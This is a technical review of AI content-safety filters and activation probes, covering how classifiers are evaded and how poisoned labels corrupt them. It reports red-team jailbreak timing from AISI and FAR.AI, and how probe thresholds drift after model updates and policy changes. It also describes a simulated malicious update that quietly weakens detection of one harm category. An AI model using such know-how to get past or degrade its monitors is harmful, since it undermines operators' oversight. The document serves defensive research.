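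An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when engineers retrain them. Performance can also decline much less than it did in the Android study. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector trained on three months of a malware collection called BODMAS and tested on each later month with its threshold fixed. AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold chosen for a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced rates of 0.35% and 0.62% in two of the months. Malware from families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. Monthly retraining raised the share of all malware caught in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%.

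None of these experiments isolates the effect of adversaries. Apps also change for ordinary reasons, and malware authors in 2015 were presumably trying to avoid commercial antivirus products, not two research prototypes. Splitting the data by time therefore tests a filter against attackers who were reacting to other filters, and attackers who react to the filter being tested could do more damage.

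### Evasion and polluted training data

In *Man vs. Machine* (2014), Wang, Wang and colleagues examined that harder case by simulation. They studied websites where customers pay people to spread spam or follow accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. From the sites' published records of completed jobs, they identified 28,947 accounts that had done paid work. They trained several classifiers to distinguish these accounts from normal ones using 35 measurements of behaviour. The best, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), was 95% accurate overall and 99% accurate on workers who had completed more than 100 jobs.

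The researchers then altered the workers' measurements in the data to resemble those of normal users, and counted how many workers the unchanged classifiers missed. They varied how much the attackers knew:

- With full knowledge of the classifier and a separate plan for each worker, 20% to 50% of workers escaped by changing one measurement. Changing five was enough for 99% to escape each of the four classifiers tested.
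- With full knowledge but one plan shared by everyone, workers had to change 15 measurements to reach 99%.
- With knowledge of normal users but not of the classifier, up to 98% escaped the most vulnerable classifier after 15 changes. When workers chose the 15 at random, fewer than 40% escaped.

A shared plan requires more changes because it has to suit everyone, but workers don't each have to search for their own. Wang and colleagues also found that classifiers specialised in the busiest workers were easier to evade, even though they were more accurate on unaltered data. Those classifiers were tuned to strongly abnormal behaviour, so workers could escape detection by acting slightly more normally.

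Attackers can also corrupt the training data. The labels in this study came from the job sites, whose owners profit from the work and could falsify their records. Wang and colleagues simulated this by mislabelling normal accounts as paid workers. When the training data contained about one mislabelled account for each real worker, the false-positive rate rose by more than 10 percentage points for the random forest and by less than 5 for the most resistant classifier. Mislabelling carefully selected accounts did more damage than mislabelling random ones and could raise error rates by more than 20 points. The share of real workers missed barely changed, so the main harm was that more ordinary users were wrongly flagged.

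In another simulation, the site owners made all their workers behave more normally, in both the training and the test data. This raised error rates by about 4 points at most, far less than falsified labels did. The lesson for AI filters is to be careful with labels that outsiders can influence, such as user reports, and with data used for recalibration.

These experiments only simulated evasion by workers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the measurements as independent and equally hard to change. But a worker who needs many followers to spread spam can't easily appear to have few, so the simulated escape rates are probably too high for many workers.

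### Why a fixed benchmark says little about an adaptive opponent

A benchmark score is an average over the attacks its makers included, but an adaptive attacker looks for the attack the filter handles worst. If 99% of a benchmark's harmful items used tactic A and 1% used tactic B, the filter in the first example would score 94.5%. It would still catch only 40% of the attempts by an attacker who discovered B. The score also doesn't measure how well the filter detects tactics the benchmark's makers didn't know.

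Benchmarks for AI filters overstate performance even when nobody is adapting attacks to evade them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmless prompts and attacks on language models, 105,000 items in all, and trained linear probes on the activations of four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and tested the probe on it after training on the other 17, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

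The likely cause is the accidental cues described in the previous section. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognised an item's source could infer its label, and a separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But datasets that mixed harmful and harmless items also showed large drops, and standard techniques for removing such cues did not eliminate the drops.

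Leaving out a whole dataset is a better test than a random split, but the items in it are still fixed. Fomin treats adaptive attacks as a separate problem and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks. For this reason developers also pay people, called red teams, to attack a system and find its weaknesses, as Cunningham and colleagues did with Anthropic's filters.

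### Raising the attacker's cost

Even if a determined attacker can eventually get past any filter, a filter is usually considered worth improving if attacks then take so much effort or money that most people give up. This follows from the game, where Adversary changes a message only if it gains more from success than it loses by making the change.

In the two-tactic example, suppose each attempt takes an hour and succeeds or fails independently of the others. An attacker using A needs 20 attempts on average, or 20 hours, while one using B needs about 1 hour and 40 minutes. Someone who thinks success is worth five hours of work will use B but not A. If engineers raise detection of B to 95%, that person stops until a faster tactic appears, while someone who thinks success is worth 100 hours carries on.

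Facebook ran its defences on this principle. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) divides an attack into four phases: the attack runs unnoticed, the defenders detect it and prepare a response, the response works, and the attacker finds a way around it. The attacker benefits during the first two phases, so the company tried to shorten those and lengthen the others. It preferred to detect attacks by features that are hard for attackers to change, even where features that are easier to change would have made the classifier more accurate.

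Stein and colleagues also valued speed over accuracy. They would rather have a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They describe their own employer's system and give no measurements of attackers' profits. Their reasoning also suits spam filters, where the damage grows with volume, better than filters against biological weapons, where one complete answer may be enough to do harm.

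The most direct measure of how hard it is to get past an AI system's safeguards is the time an expert needs to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to comply most of the time across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on the newer system. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

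The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to get past and others about five hours. The speaker attributes the gains mainly to effort and investment, not to more capable models, and reports much less progress where attackers can alter a model's parameters to remove its safeguards.

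Expert time measures how long it takes to discover a tactic, which can differ from how long it takes to use it. If an expert spends ten hours finding a tactic and 1,000 people copy it, the search time averages 36 seconds per user. A 40-fold increase in search time therefore protects best against people who work alone. Once someone has shared a tactic, protection depends more on how quickly the deployer notices it and updates the filter.

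## What happens when the AI model behind the filter is replaced?

Developers regularly replace the model behind a chatbot, and each replacement affects all of the traffic at once. A new model writes differently, so an output filter receives different text. It also computes different activations for the same prompt, which changes the input to a probe. An input filter that reads only the user's text avoids both changes, at least until users start asking the new model for different things.

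### New text

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine filters on responses from ten chat models. Llama-Guard, a filter from Meta, had an F1 of 74.6% on responses from Koala and 44.4% on Llama 2's. At least seven of the nine filters did worst on Llama 2. Part of the gap may arise because precision, and therefore F1, falls when a chat model gives fewer harmful answers.

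They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a filter's confidence in its verdicts and the share of them that are correct. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on text from Llama 2 and 49.4% on text from another model, Solar. A threshold chosen on one model's responses may therefore be wrong for another's.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) collected eight models' responses to the same 6,795 harmful queries, each accompanied by retrieved documents, and counted how often a filter changed its verdict on a response when the documents were added to its input. Responses from Gemma 7B produced the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most for another filter, GPT-oss-20B. An operator therefore can't assume that their filter will work well with a new model just because a different filter does.

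A replacement may also produce a kind of text that the old model never wrote, such as the long reasoning that reasoning models write out before they answer. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation filter had an F1 between 13% and 71% on different datasets of this reasoning. The paper's own filter, trained on such text, lost only 2% to 4% of its F1 on datasets outside its training distribution.

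To test an output filter on a new model, an operator has to generate new responses and label them, because stored exchanges contain the old model's answers. A probe that reads only the prompt is easier to test, since the operator can run old prompts with known labels through the new model.

### New activations

A linear probe computes z = w·x + b, and training fits w and b to the old model's activations, x. If the new model produces x′ instead of x for the same prompt, the score changes by w·(x′ − x). Changes at right angles to w don't affect the score, however large they are, but even a small change along w can push many prompts over the threshold. If the new model has a different number of activations in each layer, w·x′ can't be computed and the operator needs a new probe.

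Shire and Kim measured how much this matters. They trained probes on one version of a model, froze the probes and their thresholds, and ran them on the next version. They tested 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of these tests on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. In each test, they trained five probes on 3,200 prompts each and chose the layer where the probes ranked prompts best. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts.

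The first phase had only 1,000 harmless prompts for setting the threshold, so its position depended on about ten of them. Shire and Kim therefore split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part to set the threshold and another to test it, and averaged the results. They counted the filter as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less.

Most tests in the first phase replaced a base model, which has learned only to continue text, with the chat version made from it. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests. Most tests in the second phase replaced one chat version or training stage with the next. The rate at least doubled in two of those nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The table shows six of the 18 tests.

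| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
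| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 divisions, so it does not equal the ratio of those two rates.) On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, that increase would mean about 150,000 wrong flags a day instead of 10,000. The probe also caught twice as much harm, because scores rose for both harmful and harmless prompts.

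The change in the last row is more dangerous. False flags almost disappeared but detection fell by half, so an operator who watches user complaints would probably think the filter had improved. Only one of the 16 updates had this effect, which is too few to estimate how common it is.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 tests. An operator who checked only AUROC after the update would have concluded that every probe still worked.

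False positives rose sharply on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. XSTest, a public test set, has 250 of these prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. At one middle layer, the frozen Mistral probe flagged 5.3% of them on the base model and 48.0% on the chat version.

The two phases do not show that replacing a base model is riskier than updating a chat model, because the methods also differed. Shire and Kim used raw prompts in the first phase and each chat model's own prompt format in the second, and they chose the first set of updates without a written rule. The results also depended on which activations the probe used. When Shire and Kim took activations from the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's words, none of the second-phase updates doubled the false-positive rate, and two updates that had not halved it before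 now did.

A more controlled experiment suggests that the content of the training matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on either general instructions or safety data, using the same number of training steps. After training on the safety dataset that shared no items with their test prompts, the false-positive rate missed its target by five to six times as much, on a logarithmic scale, as it did after training on general instructions. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that signals harm. The damage was greatest after only 25 steps. Each version came from a single training run.

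### Why the false-positive rate moves so much

The threshold sits far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small movement has a large proportional effect. Suppose harmless scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false-positive rate at threshold T is

false-positive rate = Φ̄((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ̄(u) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies above u. Before the update, let μ = 0 and σ = 1. A 1% threshold is then T = 2.33, because 1% of a standard Gaussian lies above 2.33.

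1. The update raises every harmless score by 0.5. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1 = 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, and 3.4% of harmless prompts exceed it.
2. The update also makes the scores 1.2 times as spread out. The distance becomes (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations, and about 6.4% exceed it.

The example also includes harmful prompts, whose scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update and then shift and spread in the same way.

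| Change in all scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Raised by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Raised by 0.5 and 1.2 times as spread out | 6.4% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Lowered by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |

AUROC stays the same because each change keeps the scores in the same order. The table shows the same pattern as the real updates, including the one that made the filter miss more harm.

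With a looser threshold of 5%, the same rise of 0.5 multiplies the false-positive rate by about 2.5, compared with 3.4 at the 1% threshold, but it adds more false flags in total because the rate goes from 5% to 12.6%. In Shire and Kim's tests, the rate at least doubled in ten of 18 cases at the 1% threshold and in five at the 5% threshold.

Their two-moment model applies the same reasoning to real scores, without assuming that they are Gaussian. It takes each harmless prompt's old score s and moves it to

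μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The model then counts how many of the moved scores reach the threshold. (The mean and the standard deviation are based on the first two "moments" of a distribution, hence the name.)

Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions for the second phase before seeing its scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, their model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. Many of these were easy to match because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved by more than that factor, the model succeeded in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that ignored the change in spread. Because the model needs scores from the new version, it can be used to explain a change after the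 update but not to forecast it.

### Checking and resetting the threshold

The same two numbers provide a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, runs them through the new model and calculates

estimated change = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the Gaussian example, the ratio is 6.4%/1% = 6.4, so the check raises an alarm.

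Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first phase, the check flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the undamaged ones. A rule based on falls in AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged cases. Counting the stored prompts that exceeded the threshold before and after the update worked about as well as the estimate, flagging 93.6% of the damaged cases and clearing 88.6% of the undamaged ones. A general test for any change in the scores flagged slightly more of the damaged cases, but also almost half of the undamaged ones.

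If the rate has moved, the operator can reset the threshold while leaving the probe itself alone:

1. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new model.
2. Score their activations with the old probe.
3. Set the new threshold so that at most 1% of those prompts reach it.

In the Gaussian example, the new threshold is 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.33 = 3.29, which restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% true-positive rate. With 1,000 stored prompts, the reset returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase tests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests the same kind of reset, which moves only the threshold and uses only harmless prompts, on models compromised by fine-tuning on a few examples.

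A reset does not always restore the old level of detection. For the Mistral update in the first row of the earlier table, the true-positive rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. On the second dataset, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other first-phase tests, the rate stayed close to its old value or rose.

The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless traffic for which the operator chose the threshold. The operator needs the prompts themselves, not just their old scores. Outsiders must not be able to change the stored set, because anyone who can add harmful prompts to it can push the threshold so high that the filter catches almost nothing.

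Harmless prompts also can't reveal a drop in detection for only one kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated a malicious update that targeted one category at a time. For one of the three categories, detection fell without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check in three of five training runs. A small set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, revealed the drop each time. They designed this check after seeing the attack's results and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

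### Simulated updates

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reached a much more alarming conclusion. They used a balanced set of 10,000 online comments to train a toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent whole texts. They then simulated an update by adding random noise to the embeddings, rather than by replacing the language model, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

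The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that an operator who monitors average confidence could miss a complete failure, and that developers should have to retrain such classifiers with every model update.

The noise was much larger than their description suggests. They describe a disturbance of about 2% of the embedding's length, which would turn the embedding by about 1 degree. But their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 separately to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total length of that noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, and the embedding's length is 1. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so the noise turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

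The size of the shift alone doesn't explain the collapse, because some real updates move activations just as far. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each and to a distilled version, which another team had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. Distillation rotated the activations for the same prompt by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. For the chat versions, it changed by between −0.006 and +0.027.

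The more important difference is that Sahoo and colleagues drew new noise for each text. After a real update, the model processes every prompt with the same new weights, so similar prompts tend to move in similar ways, and much of the movement can be at right angles to w. Independent noise raises some harmful texts' scores and lowers others', which mixes harmful and harmless texts together. In the Gaussian example, raising all scores by 0.5 left AUROC at 0.98, but adding independent noise three times as wide as the original spread would reduce it to about 0.75.

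Sahoo and colleagues also report that performance collapsed when they added the same small vector to every embedding. This result is hard to reconcile with their formulas, because adding the same vector should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUROC almost unchanged. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that the size of drift in production is unknown.

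Their warning about confidence still matters, because an update can ruin a threshold without making the probe less confident. Similarity between the old and new models is also poor evidence that an update is safe. Shire and Kim compared the hidden states of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical. Every layer they compared scored at least 0.993, but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

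### Larger losses after fine-tuning

Some real updates damage the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two open chat models, then updated the models using quantization and LoRA. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, update, layer, probe and monitoring task.

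| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The results also depended on what the probe detects. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for those that detect harmful prompts, and 8% for those that separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. Two of the fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes use.

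*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found similar losses. After a model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC. Probes that instead measured how closely a prompt's activations resembled those of a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors, lost less than 5 points on average.

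Shire and Kim saw smaller changes in their own LoRA experiments, with a median fall in AUROC of about 0.009, and could not explain why. One possible reason is that they used the layer that worked best before the update, while Duan's figures cover six fixed layers and Bakker and Louizos averaged over layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim found falls of up to 0.106. An operator would normally deploy the probe at a good layer, so an average over all layers probably exaggerates the loss in practice. The studies also used different models, tasks and training data.

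Even when AUROC fell, the activations usually still contained the information the probe needed. Duan trained new probes on the updated model in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested realignment, a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. Realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case only had to regain half of the lost AUROC or rise above 0.70 to count as repaired.

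Realignment is less reliable at returning the false-positive rate to its target. Duan did not specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried two methods on their first-phase tests, second-phase tests and LoRA models, with nine cases in each group. The false-positive rate still differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. An operator who realigns a probe still has to measure the error rates at its threshold.

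### Does every update require retraining?

Evidence from real updates shows that not every update requires retraining. In seven of Shire and Kim's 18 tests, the false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two of its old value, and most quantized models in Duan's study needed no repair. When Shire and Kim retrained probes on the updated models, AUROC typically changed by only about 0.002. For many of these updates, collecting labels and training a new probe would have helped little more than setting a new threshold.

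Retraining is necessary when the new model's layers have a different size, and it may be necessary when no threshold separates harmful from harmless items well enough any longer. An output filter may also need new examples when the model starts producing a new kind of text. A later section covers how to choose between a reset and retraining.

The evidence supports measuring the filter again after every update. Tsatsos judged old probes reusable because their AUROC held up, but the same experiments show that a reusable probe can still have a bad threshold. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Nobody had tuned that threshold for a low false-positive rate, so a production filter should start with a much lower rate, but that rate could rise in the same way.

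All of these studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The companies that run the largest commercial models have not published comparable before-and-after measurements, so an operator of one of those models has to run the test on its own probe and threshold.

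## What happens when the content policy changes?

A change of content policy is concept drift caused by a decision. On the day the new policy takes effect, the correct label for some texts changes, and some of the filter's training labels become wrong.

### A narrowed category

Suppose a service blocks every question about weapons, then narrows the category to questions about making weapons or buying them illegally. Of its 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 1,000 are about weapons, and 100 of those fall into the narrower category. The filter flags 95% of weapons questions, whether or not they fall into the narrower category, and 0.1% of all other exchanges.

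| Per day | Old policy | New policy, same filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden exchanges | 1,000 | 100 |
| Forbidden exchanges flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Permitted exchanges flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,850 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 5% |

The filter flags the same 1,950 or so exchanges under both policies, so a dashboard of inputs, scores or flags would show no change. Resetting the threshold, which repairs many probes after a model update, probably wouldn't help. The training data gave a question about the history of muskets the same label as a question about building a gun, so the filter may give them similar scores.

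The old test set also needs new labels. A filter that followed the new policy well would flag only about a tenth of the weapons questions in it, and engineers who forgot to relabel them would think the filter had failed. If the new policy widens a category instead, a filter trained on the old labels lets through newly forbidden texts that resemble examples labelled harmless.

### Relabelling and retraining

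OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier never sees the policy, only examples labelled under it. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining. Narrowing a category is usually less work than widening it, because annotators only need to recheck the examples labelled harmful in that category. When a category is widened, they have to search the much larger set of examples labelled harmless.

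Annotators can avoid some of this work by recording facts instead of verdicts. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for image filters in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Three AI models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A rule then computed the label from those answers. For example, one policy might permit nudity only in medical or educational images, while another forbids it everywhere.

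When the policy changes, engineers can rewrite the rule and recompute every label, but only if the recorded facts include the distinction the new policy makes. If annotators had recorded whether a question mentioned a weapon but not whether it asked how to make one, they would have to go through the examples again for a policy that depends on the second fact. The labels also contain errors or unclear cases, since people who judged the test images without seeing the computed labels matched those labels 88% to 90% of the time.

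### Generating new examples from the written policy

To change the policy behind Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, engineers edit the written constitution, use language models to generate new training examples from it, and retrain the classifiers. The update to Fable 5's biology filter followed this process.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, describe a similar process in detail, although they used it to make test data:

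1. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and social media.
2. GPT-4o extracted more than 1,000 specific clauses from them and grouped these into more than 400 risk categories.
3. Language models with weaker safety training wrote examples that violated a given clause.
4. Further prompting produced a harmless counterpart to each example on the same topic.

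The last step is especially useful after the policy narrows. If the training data pairs questions about making weapons with questions about the history of weapons, a classifier can't label both correctly just by recognising the topic.

Generated examples are faster to produce than human labels, but they depend on how the language model interpreted the policy. If a clause is ambiguous, the same misreading may appear in thousands of labels. The classifier may also learn the generating model's writing style, as ExpGuard may have done.

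The benefit may not extend far beyond the policies used to generate the examples. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding examples generated from one policy benchmark's training set to the training data of a 0.6-billion-parameter filter raised its score on that benchmark's test set from 64.78 to 70.26. The filter's scores on two other benchmarks barely improved.

### Models that read the policy

A policy-reading model receives the policy's text along with each item it judges, so the deployer can change the policy by editing that text, without retraining the model. In the weapons example, the edit might be a single sentence.

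OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model of this kind, in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It is based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI often launches a new model under a strict policy and relaxes it as the company learns more about the risks. Changing the policy this way is faster with Safety Reasoner than retraining a classifier. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written for gpt-oss-safeguard but usable with other models, according to Blasting News' *OpenAI lancia strumenti open source per la sicurezza AI dei giovani* (2026).

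This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that gave models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and the general model behind gpt-oss-safeguard 32.5%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

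Simply putting a policy in front of a model doesn't guarantee that its verdict will depend on the policy. Song and colleagues therefore trained their own policy-reading filter on pairs in which the image stays the same and only the policy differs. Part of the training loss is

loss = max(0, m − [s(unsafe | forbidding policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the gap that the engineers want between the two scores. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the loss is 0.8, so training pushes the scores apart. If they are 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is zero. A model that blocks every alarming image regardless of the policy gets the full loss of 1.

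### How well models follow a changed policy

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 language models on the same 2,000 English texts under four policies, one each for news livestream comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and coding platform discussions. The shopping policy forbids all insults, while the esports policy forbids insults about gender and permits most others. Three language models chose the labels that were counted as correct, and people decided the cases in which all three disagreed.

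Six models chosen to cover a range of ability had average F1 scores of 54% to 61% across the four policies. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, but it was also one of the three models that chose the labels, which may have helped it. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the six models' average F1 by 3 points.

GPT-4.1's precision was 72% under the shopping policy and 51% under the esports policy. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the policy permits them. That may be true, but part of the gap is probably because fewer of the texts break the esports policy, which would lower precision even if the model's error rates stayed the same. The published counts of each type of violation suggest that at least 590 texts break the shopping policy and at most about 500 break the esports policy.

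The GMP results cover general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier. Dong and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, and they excluded the original gpt-oss models because those models often refused to judge the texts. The smaller one failed on more than 90% of the texts under three of the four policies.

Song and colleagues tested newer models on 2,000 combinations of image and policy. Almost all of the 265 images were forbidden under some policies and permitted under others. Their Policy Shift Score gives credit only when a model handles such a reversal correctly.

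| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2 | 2.1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8 | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

GuardReasoner had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never handled a policy reversal correctly. F1 alone is poor evidence that a model follows the policy, because a model that flags everything gets an F1 of about 67% when half the items are forbidden.

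PolicyShiftGuard, the filter that Song and colleagues trained on pairs, did best overall, but its F1 fell from 86.8% on the kinds of policies used in training to 67.0% on policies held out of training. A smaller version fell from 85.6% to 47.8%. A deployer who writes an unusual policy should therefore expect a higher error rate than the overall average.

Exceptions and unfamiliar terms make policies harder to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy, and asked them to list every clause the conversation violated. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the clauses were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some clauses modified others, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

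The models would be better filters than those figures suggest. The policies averaged about 21 clauses, so if mistakes on different clauses were independent, a model that judged 97% of clauses correctly would get every clause right only about 53% of the time. A filter that only has to block or allow an exchange can also make the right decision despite misjudging some clauses. Even so, under the same assumption, the fall from 54.0% to 12.9% means roughly three times as many mistakes per clause.

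Filters with a built-in policy may not cover the deployer's policy at all. Kang and colleagues tested 19 such filters on more than 100,000 items based on the documents they had collected. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 62.1% on items from messaging platforms' policies but 5.3% on items from the EU AI Act. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had 71.1% and 67.9% on the same two groups. The experiment measured coverage of many policies, but no policy changed during the test.

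It also reports that Llama Guard's average F1 on Instagram's policy rose from 29.4% for the first version to 60.5% for the fourth. But F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7% to 73.4% between the third and fourth versions. After retraining for a new policy, engineers should therefore also test the categories that the policy did not change.

### Cost, consistency and audit trails

Policy-reading models can require a lot of computation because many of them write out reasoning for every item. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches. To limit this, it uses small classifiers to find content in areas such as biology and self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. Cunningham and colleagues also put a first stage that needs little computation in front of one that needs more. With two stages, a policy change within biology may require only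 an edit to the policy text, while a new forbidden subject may require a new first-stage classifier.

If the policy stays the same, a filter may not need to reason. For *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. It averaged an F1 of 82.9% on public benchmarks, compared with 82.1% for a reasoning filter with about 1 billion parameters and 82.5% for one with 3 billion. LeanGuard used about a hundredth of the computation of the 1-billion-parameter filter.

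These models differ in more than whether they reason, so Na also trained one language model with and without reasoning on the same examples, and both versions scored 81.4%. But at a strict threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning filter caught 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning filter's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank the items less finely.

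Na cautions that current benchmarks may be too easy to show the benefit of reasoning, and expects reasoning to help more with policies that require several steps. The benchmarks also use fixed labels, so they don't test how well a classifier adapts to a policy change. Na argues that LeanGuard would take fewer resources to retrain after such a change because its examples need no written reasoning, and a quarter of the training data was enough to reach an F1 of 81.4%. Retraining would still require examples labeled under the new policy.

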